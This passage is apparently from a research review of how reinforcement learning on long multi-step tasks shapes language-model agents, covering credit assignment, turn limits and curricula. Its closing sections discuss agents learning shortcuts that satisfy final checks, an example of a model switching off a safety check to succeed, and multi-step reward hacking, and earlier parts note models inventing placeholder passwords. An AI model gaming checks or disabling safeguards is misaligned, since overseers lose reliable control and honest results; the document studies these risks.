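If averaging rewards length for its own sake, changing it should save computation without much loss of ability. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. The averaging method mainly changed how efficiently a model learned and had little effect on how good it eventually became. They also stopped overlong reasoning by inserting an instruction to finish and answer.

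The same problem can arise when models take actions. *ARLArena* (2026), a framework for training agents, warns that averaging within each attempt penalizes long failures too little. In the DeepChem example, a failed attempt of forty turns would receive a weaker penalty per token than a failed attempt of ten. A model trained this way might continue longer after things go wrong, and an observer could mistake this effect of averaging for a learned commitment to the goal.

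### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* presents self-checking as emerging during reinforcement learning, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found a fair amount of it in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from. While working on a problem about Pascal's triangle, for example, the base model wrote that it was overthinking and should try again. This is probably because the pretraining text, by DeepSeek's own account, included a lot of mathematics and code, and so a good deal of worked reasoning. DeepSeek also reports that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

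Other researchers found the same behavior in other pretrained models, though sometimes only rarely. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reported a rate of about 0.6% on a set of math problems. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers gave models reasoning that contained an error, followed by the word "Wait", and found that models could notice the error well before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make even a rare behavior common if it helps earn reward.

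*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called Countdown. Qwen already tended to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals and reason backward from the target, and it improved far more during reinforcement learning. Llama also improved substantially when the researchers first trained it on a small number of examples of these behaviors. How much planning a model learns from the same kind of training can therefore depend on what it already does beforehand.

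It is less clear that self-checking improves answers. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that on nearly half of the questions they examined, its responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied more than a million chains of thought from hundreds of stages of training. They looked for changes of strategy partway through, which is a stricter test than counting words that signal reflection. Such changes were rare, didn't become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy, so "aha moments" probably explain little of how reinforcement learning improved the models' reasoning. Prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain did reliably improve accuracy.

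### Long in tokens, short in interaction

A 30,000-token chain of thought is a long episode measured in tokens, but its interaction length is only one action. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the model's situation at each point as the question plus everything it has written so far. Each new token only adds to that text. Nothing outside the model changes until it answers, and the answer ends the episode.

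DeepSeek's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems, each with a bug report, faulty code and tests, much like the DeepChem task. A model without tools has to write the whole fix in one response. It can reason about where the row count goes wrong and trace the code line by line, but it can't run a script to check its guess. In a similar example from the blog post *Zero Intervention, Short Thinking, and More Actions*, someone looking for a website that meets several requirements may have to open each site to check, however much they think beforehand. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) starts from this limitation and trains models to take more actions.

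Training on long chains of thought can still teach a model several skills that long tasks need, such as abandoning a line of algebra that leads nowhere, checking an intermediate result before relying on it, and splitting a problem into cases. As with writing tests, checking a result uses some tokens and is more worthwhile when many later steps depend on it. In this limited sense, such training can select for instrumental subgoals, such as proving a small result to use it later.

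Long reasoning also gives the model some practice at what Soares called reorienting, because it must return to the same question after an approach fails. But the obstacles come from the problem or from the model's own mistakes. The model never encounters a locked file, a program that behaves unexpectedly, or a person who asks it to stop. It also cannot gain money or access that would help it later in the episode. Tokens are the only resource it can run out of, and researchers did not train models to divide a token allowance among several problems until later.

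Mistakes also do less damage while the model is only thinking. A bad idea uses some tokens and may mislead the reasoning that follows, but the model can drop it. In a sandbox, a bad command can delete a file the model needs. Training on chains of thought alone therefore gives the model no direct practice in taking care before irreversible actions. R1-Zero's training also had no obstacles that people had deliberately put there, so its results can't show whether a habit of trying another way would extend to such obstacles.

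Some evidence suggests that better reasoning carries over to practical work. o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, even though OpenAI hadn't trained it to run code or edit files. But the software around the model followed a set procedure, so the result is weak evidence that o1-preview could decide for itself what to do next. DeepSeek used the same software and saw a similar gain. Its final R1 model fixed 49.2% of the bugs, while DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, fixed 42.0%. The gap was much larger on AIME, a math competition, where R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. DeepSeek attributed the small gain in software engineering to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because each attempt took so long to evaluate that it slowed the whole training process.

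## 2025: training episodes lengthen as actions in an environment

DeepSeek initially let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per response, and each response was a single action. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (February 2025), Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a model to operate a set of simulated apps. Each episode had about as many tokens as an R1-Zero response but included up to 40 actions.

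The number of tokens in an episode doesn't grow in proportion to the number of actions. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report on a Korean language model, training attempts at software problems averaged 40 turns and 37,000 tokens, while attempts at general assistant tasks averaged 11 turns and 4,000 tokens. The software attempts had less than four times as many turns but about nine times as many tokens.

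Repeated short attempts can't always replace a longer one. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The model needs one search to find the director's name and a second to look up that person. Unless it remembers the name from pretraining, it can't write the second query in advance, no matter how many single-search attempts it makes.

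### How training handles many turns

AppWorld, the environment that Chen and colleagues used, simulates nine everyday apps, including email, payments and a phone. The model operates them by writing Python code that can call any of 457 functions. In one example, a user owes Alice and Bob money for a trip and asks the model to pay them the amounts they requested by text message. The model writes code to search the messages and ends its turn with a stop token. AppWorld runs the code and adds the output to the transcript. The output is a text from Alice asking for a third of a $330 hotel bill. The model reads this, sends Alice $110, and starts looking for Bob's messages. The apps keep their state between turns, so a payment to the wrong person would remain in place on later turns.

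The finished transcript contains text from both the model and the apps, but the update changes the probability of only the model's own tokens. The model's next action still depends on Alice's message. If the update covered her message too, it would train the model to write such messages itself instead of looking them up.

As in the DeepChem training, the update compares several attempts at the same task, here six, and the credit horizon covers the whole episode. But an attempt can earn partial reward, because its score is the share of the task's automatic checks that it passes. Some checks test for changes the user didn't ask for, so an attempt that finishes the job can still lose reward for making them.

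### What changed in AppWorld

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, on just 72 tasks. Its success rate rose from 39% to 71% on ordinary test tasks, and from 21% to 46% on harder ones that involved unfamiliar apps. OpenAI's o1 managed 62% and 37%. They also compared the model's behavior before and after training on a separate set of practice tasks:

| Behavior | Before | After |
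|---|---|---|
| Documentation lookups per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Code errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Frequency of giving up on a failed call | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| "Assume" and related words per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| The word "dummy" per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |

"Dummy" usually meant that the model had made up a placeholder, such as a fake password, instead of finding the real one. The untrained model also tended to drop a subtask after an error. For example, when a search of the phone's contacts failed because the model hadn't logged in, it concluded that it couldn't use the phone app and moved on. The trained model more often worked out what was wrong and tried again, which is persistence in the sense used here.

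Code errors became rarer by almost the same factor as giving up did, so a simple count of the times the model gave up would have fallen even if the model had become no more persistent. The drop is evidence of greater persistence only if the figure is a rate per failed call, as the paper's wording suggests.

After training, the model could also reach the same result in many ways. In 100 attempts at a task that required it to "like" payments involving the user's roommates, it succeeded 98 times and used 94 different sequences of calls, so it had clearly not memorized a script. But Chen and colleagues never varied the limit of 40 actions, so their results can't show whether episode length mattered. A model trained on shorter tasks with the same confusing functions might also have learned to read the documentation.

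### Training with limits of 5, 10 and 20 actions

*Thinking vs. Doing* (June 2025) did vary the limit. It used WebArena, a set of working replicas of websites, including a shop, a Reddit-style forum and a content management system (CMS) for running an online store. The model could click, type, scroll, go back, start a new search, or stop and answer.

Before any training, the researchers compared letting the model take more actions with having it reason more. Whenever the model declared a task finished, a prompt told it to check the page and think again. In one case, the model then noticed that it had found the right address but hadn't made the change the task required. Repeated checks raised the success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Using a similar number of tokens to reason longer before each action, or to choose among several candidate actions, raised it by less than 3 points. These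 differences are small, since 5 points is about three of the test's 62 tasks.

They then trained Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 actions, and tested each version with a limit of 30. The training method made the actions in successful attempts more likely and did not use failed attempts.

With a limit of 5 actions, the model learned quickly but then got worse with further training. In tests it often stopped early, with plenty of actions left. With a limit of 20, it took more actions but learned much more slowly, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which of many actions helped. At first it picked up habits such as going back and trying random links, and became more reliable only after several rounds. The longer limit helped on the CMS, where tasks required exploration, but made little difference on simpler sites such as the forum.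 The number of tokens per action fell slightly during training, so the model wasn't reasoning more before each step.

This is closer to a test of horizon length than anything in the AppWorld study, but the limit also changed the training data. A task that takes eight actions can't be completed under a limit of five, so the model trained with that limit never learned from such tasks. It also had fewer successful attempts to learn from, and each was shorter. The researchers identify this shortage of data as the core problem with short limits.

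Their remedy was to start with a low limit and raise it during training. One schedule added a single action per round (10, 11, 12 and so on), and another went from 10 to 20 to 30. The faster schedule reached 32.3% and the slower one 29.5%, a gap of less than two tasks. The faster one also beat the fixed limit of 20 by nearly 3 points with 40% fewer training steps. The researchers then used a rising limit in much larger experiments, with these success rates:

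| Limit during training | WebVoyager, 427 tasks on real websites | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 actions | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 actions | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a limit of 30 from the start was worse than no training. In the larger WebArena experiment, the earlier advantage of long limits on the CMS tasks didn't recur. The model solved 15.6% of them after training with a limit of 10, 9.7% with a limit of 30, and 15.5% with a rising limit.

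Other groups have also found that long limits can destabilize training. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained models on search tasks with limits of 5 and 10 turns. Performance with the longer limit was better at first but then collapsed, and a limit that rose in stages did best. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, by contrast, training with the longer limit was slow from the start. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained a research agent with a limit that rose to 75 turns, and reports that a comparison run that began at 75 deteriorated.

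A rising limit doesn't always help. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) retested the schedule from *Thinking vs. Doing* with two sizes of model on AppWorld and on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The schedule gave better average success than a fixed limit of 50 actions in two of the four cases and worse in the other two.

### More actions and more goal pursuit

In the failed WebVoyager run, the model took far more actions as training went on but completed fewer tasks. The researchers call this aimless exploration. Counting actions therefore can't show whether a model has become more agentic.

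As the limit rose, the model used some of the extra actions to steer towards the outcome. One task in *Thinking vs. Doing* asked for the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. The trained model opened a recipe, hit a pop-up it couldn't close, tried another recipe that gave no temperature, and went back to the list to find one that met every condition. Earlier in training, when the limit was lower, it had also continued after a setback, but only by retrying the first recipe it found.

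The same model also explored when it didn't need to. On Amazon and GitHub, it sometimes left for a search engine instead of using the site's own filters, and it did worse there than the model trained with a limit of 10. It also didn't reliably check what it found against the goal. In one case, it was looking for a software project created in 2022, noted that the one it had found dated from 2021, and submitted it anyway.

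A higher limit helps partly because it gives the model room to finish. Zhang, Meng and colleagues trained separate models with fixed limits between 10 and 80 actions. On AppWorld, the success of their smaller model, counting the best of eight attempts, rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30. Limits above 30 brought no systematic gain. On BFCL, whose tasks are simpler, success levelled off at a limit of about 20. If higher limits kept making models more determined, one might expect some further improvement on the hardest tasks, but success rates are a crude measure of determination.

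Models also don't necessarily act more just because they can. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a model could either use a tool or answer directly. It used a tool in about 27% of attempts at the start of training, and the share stayed between 20% and 35% throughout. By contrast, reinforcement learning led *MiroThinker* (2025), a research agent, to make many more tool calls. Its scores rose by 8 to 10 points on average, although some of the calls were redundant. Its reasoning also grew longer, so the shift from thinking to acting in *Thinking vs. Doing* isn't a general result.

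Some experiments from 2026 vary thinking and acting separately, though mostly when testing models rather than training them. *CLASHarness* (2026), a computer-use test, kept the limit at 20 steps and raised the reasoning setting of ten models. Five improved and four didn't change. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because repetitive reasoning loops used up its steps.

Zhai and colleagues varied the number of searches and the number of tries. They trained a model on 200 questions, with up to five searches each, and counted how many of 100 new questions it could answer at least once in 64 tries. For questions that required one search to build on another, the count rose from 77 to 81. They present this as a substantial expansion specific to such chains, but the count also rose by four, from 82 to 86, for questions where the two searches were independent. It stayed at 84 for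 math problems without a search tool. Their evidence supports the view that training helps a model use what it finds, but it is weak evidence of a special effect on long chains.

The most direct evidence about goal pursuit comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They compared the quality of a small model's next action in the same situations before and after training. The trained model, Qwen3-4B, chose better in only 46.8% of situations on programming tasks and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. When they inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn, the trained model chose better in 67.3% of the programming situations and 65.7% of the FrozenLake ones. Training also raised its success rate from these positions, from 22.9% to 38.5% in programming and from 38.6%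 to 51.3% in FrozenLake.

So the training mostly taught the model to recover from mistakes, and its ordinary moves were no better than before. That fits the idea that long episodes favor persistence. It also explains why the trained model did better than the untrained one only when it had enough turns. With all ten turns on the programming tasks, it solved 59.0% within eight attempts, against 48.3% for the untrained model. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, against 34.0%. When training allows many turns, the model can repair early mistakes and still earn the full reward, so training does little to discourage them.

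Zhu and colleagues then varied the turn limit from task to task during training and told the model what the limit was. This version solved 38.1% of tasks with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them. Training on short episodes improved its performance when turns were scarce without reducing it on long episodes. However, their main comparison is between a trained model and an untrained one, so it can't separate the effect of many turns from that of reinforcement learning in general.

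### Persistence depends on setbacks

Training can reward recovery only in attempts where something goes wrong. Suppose each action has an independent 2% chance of meeting an outside obstacle, such as a locked file. About 18% of ten-action attempts will then contain an obstacle, compared with about 55% of forty-action attempts, so longer interaction gives training more chances to reinforce getting around obstacles. The chance per action also matters. If it were 8%, about 57% of ten-action attempts would contain an obstacle, while a forty-action task in which nothing fails would give no practice at recovery. A longer chain of thought would not give this practice either, because it meets no outside obstacles.

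Developers also influence which recoveries are reinforced. *MiroThinker*'s training discarded successful attempts that included, for example, more than five network failures in a row or repeated retries of the same action, so the model could wait out a long outage, finish the task, and get no reinforcement for it. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, some of the persistence came from the prompt. The researchers instructed the model to try alternatives rather than repeat an action that wasn't working, so training strengthened behavior they had already asked for.

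Longer episodes alone don't reliably teach models to recover from errors. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) reports that smaller models often respond to a failed call by repeating it, and that ordinary reinforcement learning does little to fix this because it gives every kind of failure the same low reward. Its method adds an explanation of the error to the model's own failed attempts and has the model try several times to continue from there, which raised the recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) had tool calls fail at random during training, at rates of up to 10%. Mild failure rates barely affected the final success rate, while higher ones lowered it. The final test included no such failures, so it couldn't show whether the models had become better at recovering.

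Neither experiment shows whether a model learns when to stop. AppWorld, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, has no unsolvable tasks, so their training never rewarded the model for recognizing one. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which can be used for training as well as testing, breaks tools so that the model must try again, switch to another tool, or accept that no working route exists. Training only on the first two kinds of failure would not reward a model for distinguishing persistence from over-persistence.

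## 2025 and 2026: learning from one reward at the end of a long episode

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, models trained with a limit of 20 or 30 actions from the start learned slowly or got worse. Much of the difficulty is that a long episode usually ends in a single reward, which the training update has to spread over everything the model did. How the update spreads the reward also affects which habits the model learns, including unwanted ones.

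### From one score to an update

The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of every token the model wrote and every response the environment gave. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the policy gradient, the formula behind most of this training, has one term for each token:

∇J(θ) = average over attempts of [ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J(θ) is the average reward of a model with parameters θ, and ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model writes token aₜ after the text sₜ. R is the attempt's reward, and b is a baseline for comparison, such as the average reward. The environment's responses don't depend on the model's parameters, so their terms drop out.

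GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, replaces R − b with Aᵢ, the advantage given earlier: attempt i's reward minus its group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With G attempts in the group:

update = (1/G) × Σᵢ Aᵢ × Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢ,ₜ | sᵢ,ₜ)

This leaves out the division by response length and the limits on the size of each update. The advantage Aᵢ depends on the attempt i but not on the token t, so the method assigns the same advantage to every token the agent generated in that attempt (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026, *Environments as Scaffold*). If one of eight attempts succeeds, every token in it has an advantage of +2.65, and every token in the other seven has −0.38.

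A token should generally get credit only for rewards that come after it. Here the only reward comes after all the tokens, and developers usually set the discount factor to 1, so every token usually gets equal credit. The update still affects unlikely tokens the most, and hardly affects tokens that the model was almost certain to write.

### Why long tasks teach less per attempt

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.955, and one failed step makes the whole attempt fail. An attempt then succeeds with probability p = 0.955ⁿ. If the model makes eight attempts and all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The eight attempts include both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

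| Steps | Chance of success | Attempts per success | Groups of eight with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 1.6 | 97% |
| 20 | 40% | 2.5 | 98% |
| 50 | 10% | 10 | 57% |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.08% |

At ten steps, a few groups are useless because every attempt succeeds. At 100 steps, nearly all the useless groups contain only failures, and a developer would need about 365 attempts at each task to have the same 97% chance of a group with both successes and failures.

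Real tasks are easier when the model can repair its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also points out that small improvements can have large effects. Raising the success rate per step from 0.955 to 0.99 would raise success over 100 steps from 1% to 37%, so the problem is worst at the start of training, when the model rarely succeeds.

Even a mixed group gives poor information about individual steps. On the 100-step task, an attempt with a correct first step still fails 99% of the time, compared with 34% on the ten-step task. If a failed attempt runs to the end, about 95 of its 100 steps will have been correct, and the update makes all of those correct steps less likely. These errors cancel out over enough attempts, because correct steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but longer tasks require more attempts.

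In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They looked at cases where the model took the same action in the same situation in several attempts. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions had a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another.

In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace part of the noise to the baseline. GRPO compares every step with the group's average reward, which estimates the chance of success at the start of the task. But that chance changes along the way, rising sharply when the model finds the right web page and falling sharply when its search fails. In their search experiment, the gap between the fixed baseline and the actual chance could grow large as they allowed more turns. PPO, an older method,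 trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success at each point. In their experiments, PPO was more stable but learned more slowly because the critic had to learn first.

They also argue that the variance of an attempt's reward can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can't be literally true of a reward that is always 0 or 1, because its variance never exceeds 1/4. In the example above, the noise grows only relative to the signal.

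### Exponential cost and a short-to-long curriculum

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, analyzed that signal-to-noise ratio and tested a way around the problem. They made long tasks by chaining school math problems, so that each answer became a number in the next problem. In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money and receives $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she still needs $5. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The model works through the whole chain in one response and earns a reward only if the last answer is right. These tasks require many dependent reasoning steps but no actions in an environment.

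In their analysis, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to N × s, where N is the number of attempts in the update and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Because s falls exponentially with the length of the chain, N has to rise exponentially to compensate. In the table above, going from 100 to 200 steps would multiply the required N by 100.

The curriculum trains on single problems first, then on chains of two, three, and so on. By the time the model moves to a longer chain, it can do the earlier steps fairly reliably, so most attempts reach the new step and the reward mostly reflects how that step went. To succeed half the time on a 100-step chain, the model needs an error rate of no more than about 0.7% per step. Towards the end of each stage, then, only about one attempt in 145 fails at the new step and gives the model an example of what to avoid. For a 200-step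 chain, it is one in 290. The number of attempts needed per update therefore grows in proportion to the chain's length, and the total number grows polynomially instead of exponentially. In this simplified model, rewarding each correct step would bring a similar reduction. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier stages, and that practice on short chains can't teach the additional skills that longer ones require.

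Motwani and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on chains of up to five problems and compared the curriculum with other methods that used the same amount of computation:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
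| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The failure of training only on chains of five fits the theory. It's less obvious that the random mixture's failure does, because a fifth of the mixture was single problems that the model could often solve. Training on the mixture also left the model much worse than the untrained model on chains of two or more, which a weak signal alone wouldn't explain.

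The untrained model's results also show that the multiplication in the worked example overestimates success on chained problems. The model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved 68.5% of pairs if its errors were independent, but it solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Improving accuracy on single problems hardly helped with longer chains, which supports this conclusion. But chaining also changes the numbers in each problem, so some of the later problems may be harder in themselves.

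In practice, the computation needed for training can grow more slowly than exponentially. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on artificial logic problems with controlled proof depth. The computation required grew as a power of that depth, with an exponent between 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore multiplied the computation by about two to six.

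### The same puzzle with more moves

Chaining math problems makes a task both longer and more demanding. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates length from difficulty by using versions of the same task that need different numbers of actions but the same decision rules and reasoning. The tasks include Sudoku and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way to free a blocked car. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which borrows that paper's measure of Sudoku accuracy, counts a move as correct if it fills an empty cell with the one number that belongs there. A puzzle with fifteen empty cells therefore needs three times as many moves as one with five.

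Increasing the number of moves was enough to make training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues blame this on how hard it is to find successful sequences by trial and error and to work out which moves mattered. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that two forms of "horizon reduction" each made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation. One let the model use higher-level actions that combine several moves. The other broke the overall goal into subgoals, which agents have since begun to do for themselves.

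This is good evidence that length itself matters, and it counts against a simple version of the idea that training on long tasks produces planners. If the model almost never finishes a long task, the reward can't select for planning, persistence or anything else. Developers first have to make the task learnable, often by making it effectively shorter. Kim and colleagues measured stability and success, not goal pursuit, but the same matched design could test that too.

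### From short tasks to longer ones

Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with reduced horizons did better on longer versions of the task that they hadn't trained on, which the researchers call horizon generalization. An earlier paper, *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term for agents that learn to reach nearby goals and can then reach distant ones. It links this ability to a kind of consistency in which an agent heading for a distant goal takes the same actions as it would if its goal were a waypoint along the route.

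If horizon generalization is common, limiting the length of training episodes won't reliably limit how long a model can pursue a goal. *h1* provides some evidence of horizon generalization, though the effect was small. After training on chains of up to five problems, the model solved 3.5% of chains of six and 2.2% of chains of eight. Before training, it solved none of either length. The same training raised its score on AIME 2024 from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems.

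*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The tasks were sequences of table operations, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step, the model saw every table made so far and chose between two suggested operations, one of which was the correct next step. The researchers trained a small Qwen model (1.7 billion parameters) on sequences of four operations. It completed all 20 test tasks of that length, but only 5 of 20 with eight operations and none of 20 with sixteen. Another copy, trained on sequences of sixteen, completed 17 of 20 at that length, so the model could learn to complete most sequences that long when trained on them.

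When the researchers hid the contents of every table except the one needed for the next step, the model trained on four operations completed 20 of 20 tasks with eight operations and 18 of 20 with sixteen. This was considerable help, since an evaluator that knew the right answer decided what to hide. The model could keep going for sixteen steps, but the accumulating old tables led it to make mistakes. With all the tables visible, it picked the right operation only 50.4% of the time after the fourth step of the longer tasks, which is no better than guessing between two options, even though the researchers put it back on the correct path before each choice.

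The two studies don't contradict each other. Nie and colleagues trained their model to imitate correct actions, with no reinforcement learning, so it never practiced recovering from its own mistakes. Their tasks also change as they get longer, because tables accumulate, whereas a Sudoku grid stays the same size as it fills up. Whether a model can keep going for longer than it did in training probably depends a lot on whether step 16 resembles step 4. Larger models may also need less help. An untuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 16 of 20 tasks at the longest length with every table visible, though it was also from a newer generation.

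### Finer credit or more attempts

Researchers have tried to get more out of each long episode in several ways. BEACON, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds rewards for milestones, such as picking up the right object in ALFWorld. It splits each attempt into segments that end at a milestone, and actions closer to the milestone get more reward. It then adds two advantages:

A = A(whole attempt) + λ × A(segment)

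The first is GRPO's. The second compares an action only with what happened in other attempts that reached the same milestone, and λ sets its weight. BEACON combines a credit horizon that spans the episode with one that ends at the next milestone. A model that finds and heats a potato but puts it in the wrong place can get credit for the heating. Under GRPO, it would get the same zero as a model that made no progress.

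A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of ALFWorld tasks that need at most four actions, but on only 53.5% of tasks that need more than seven. The same model trained with BEACON succeeded on 96.8% and 92.9%. When the researchers placed BEACON's segment boundaries at random instead of at meaningful milestones, its average success fell from 91.4% to 74.2%, close to GRPO's 72.8%, so the gain came from the milestones.

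Those rewards need to be combined with a signal from the final outcome. When Wang and colleagues removed the advantage for the whole attempt, success in ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, because training could reinforce actions that reached a milestone but led to failure later. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the milestones track the final goal more closely, success after the same change was 67.9%, still above GRPO's 56.8%.

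Hindsight Policy Optimization, the method of Jiang and colleagues, doesn't need milestones. It builds on the observation that a model can express the same intention in many ways. For example, a model can ask for the American president's name with a question or a statement. GRPO treats these as unrelated actions because their tokens differ. Hindsight Policy Optimization uses a small language model to turn each action and its context into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. It compares the points from all attempts with those from successful ones, and gives more credit to steps typical of successful attempts. The final advantage is a weighted average of this step score and GRPO's score for the whole attempt.

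On seven question sets that required a search tool, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 44% with this method, 39.5% with GRPO and 40.5% with PPO. On TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, it scored 93%, compared with 87% with GRPO. The extra calculation added less than 1% to training time. One version takes its examples of success from a fixed collection, so it can learn even when every new attempt fails.

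*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards seem to stop working on long tasks for two avoidable reasons. Developers run too few attempts at each task, so hard tasks rarely produce a mixed group of successes and failures, and they make too many updates from a small set of tasks, so the model drifts and its behavior loses variety. The paper's method, CANOPY, keeps the outcome reward without assigning credit to parts of an episode. It runs more attempts at each task, learns only from attempts by the current version of the model, and penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference version. In the 100-step example, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 64 would raise the share of mixed groups from 8% to 47%.

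A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way led the public AppWorld ranking in February 2026, with 86.9% on the ordinary test tasks and 67.6% on the harder ones. *Explore More, Drift Less* reports that the model was trained on only 90 tasks. The same approach raised another model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, by 16.6 points. Some of the AppWorld score may come from letting the model take more actions in the test than in training. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that long tasks require more detailed credit than a single reward at the end.

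The three sets of results come from different models and mostly different tasks, so they don't show which method is best. BEACON needs an environment that can report milestones, Hindsight Policy Optimization needs a supply of successes to compare with, and CANOPY needs enough computing power for many attempts. BEACON rewards subgoals that the developers chose, while CANOPY leaves the model to find its own, whether or not the developers would approve of them.

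Developers can also make the environment more helpful during training. Yuan and colleagues added hints about what to do next, then switched to fuller descriptions of the situation later in training. This raised scores by an average of 2.8 points in tests without the added help. They warn that this help may make models too ready to act. On tasks where the user had left out essential information, one 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41% to 34%. The side effect wasn't consistent, however. All three training methods lowered the smaller model's score on these tasks, by 2 to 7 points, but none lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score.

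### What the reward strengthens

Uniform credit can also reinforce steps that contributed nothing to a successful attempt. Wang and colleagues show an ALFWorld attempt in which the model made an unnecessary detour but still finished the task. GRPO gave the detour the same advantage as every other step, +7.50, while BEACON gave it −1.10.

Training should not reinforce a useless step in the long run, since the step will appear in failures as often as in successes. On long tasks, though, a model may succeed only a few times early in training, and everything in those attempts is strongly reinforced. If one of them included five pointless checks of the same file, the model may start checking files more often well before further attempts average out the effect, and an observer could mistake this for diligence.

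Step scores have a similar weakness. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* argues that most of them are correlational, meaning they reward steps that look like searching or checking even when those steps don't help. Its method estimates what would have happened if the agent had left a step out or replaced it. The paper also says that agents still learn, among other things, unsupported chains of evidence and shortcuts that satisfy the final check.

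Unlike useless detours, those shortcuts help the model earn the reward. In the earlier example, the model switches off a safety check that wrongly blocks some steps. Uniform credit will strengthen this habit slowly and noisily. Unless the reward also penalizes the habit, a method that identifies exactly which steps caused success will strengthen it faster. Better credit assignment can remove useless detours, but it doesn't distinguish legitimate causes of success from improper ones.

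### Cutting the credit horizon

*MONA*, a January 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, tested another way to deal with improper steps. It left the tasks and rewards unchanged but stopped later rewards from strengthening earlier actions. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model needs several steps to earn a high reward in a way its developers wouldn't want.

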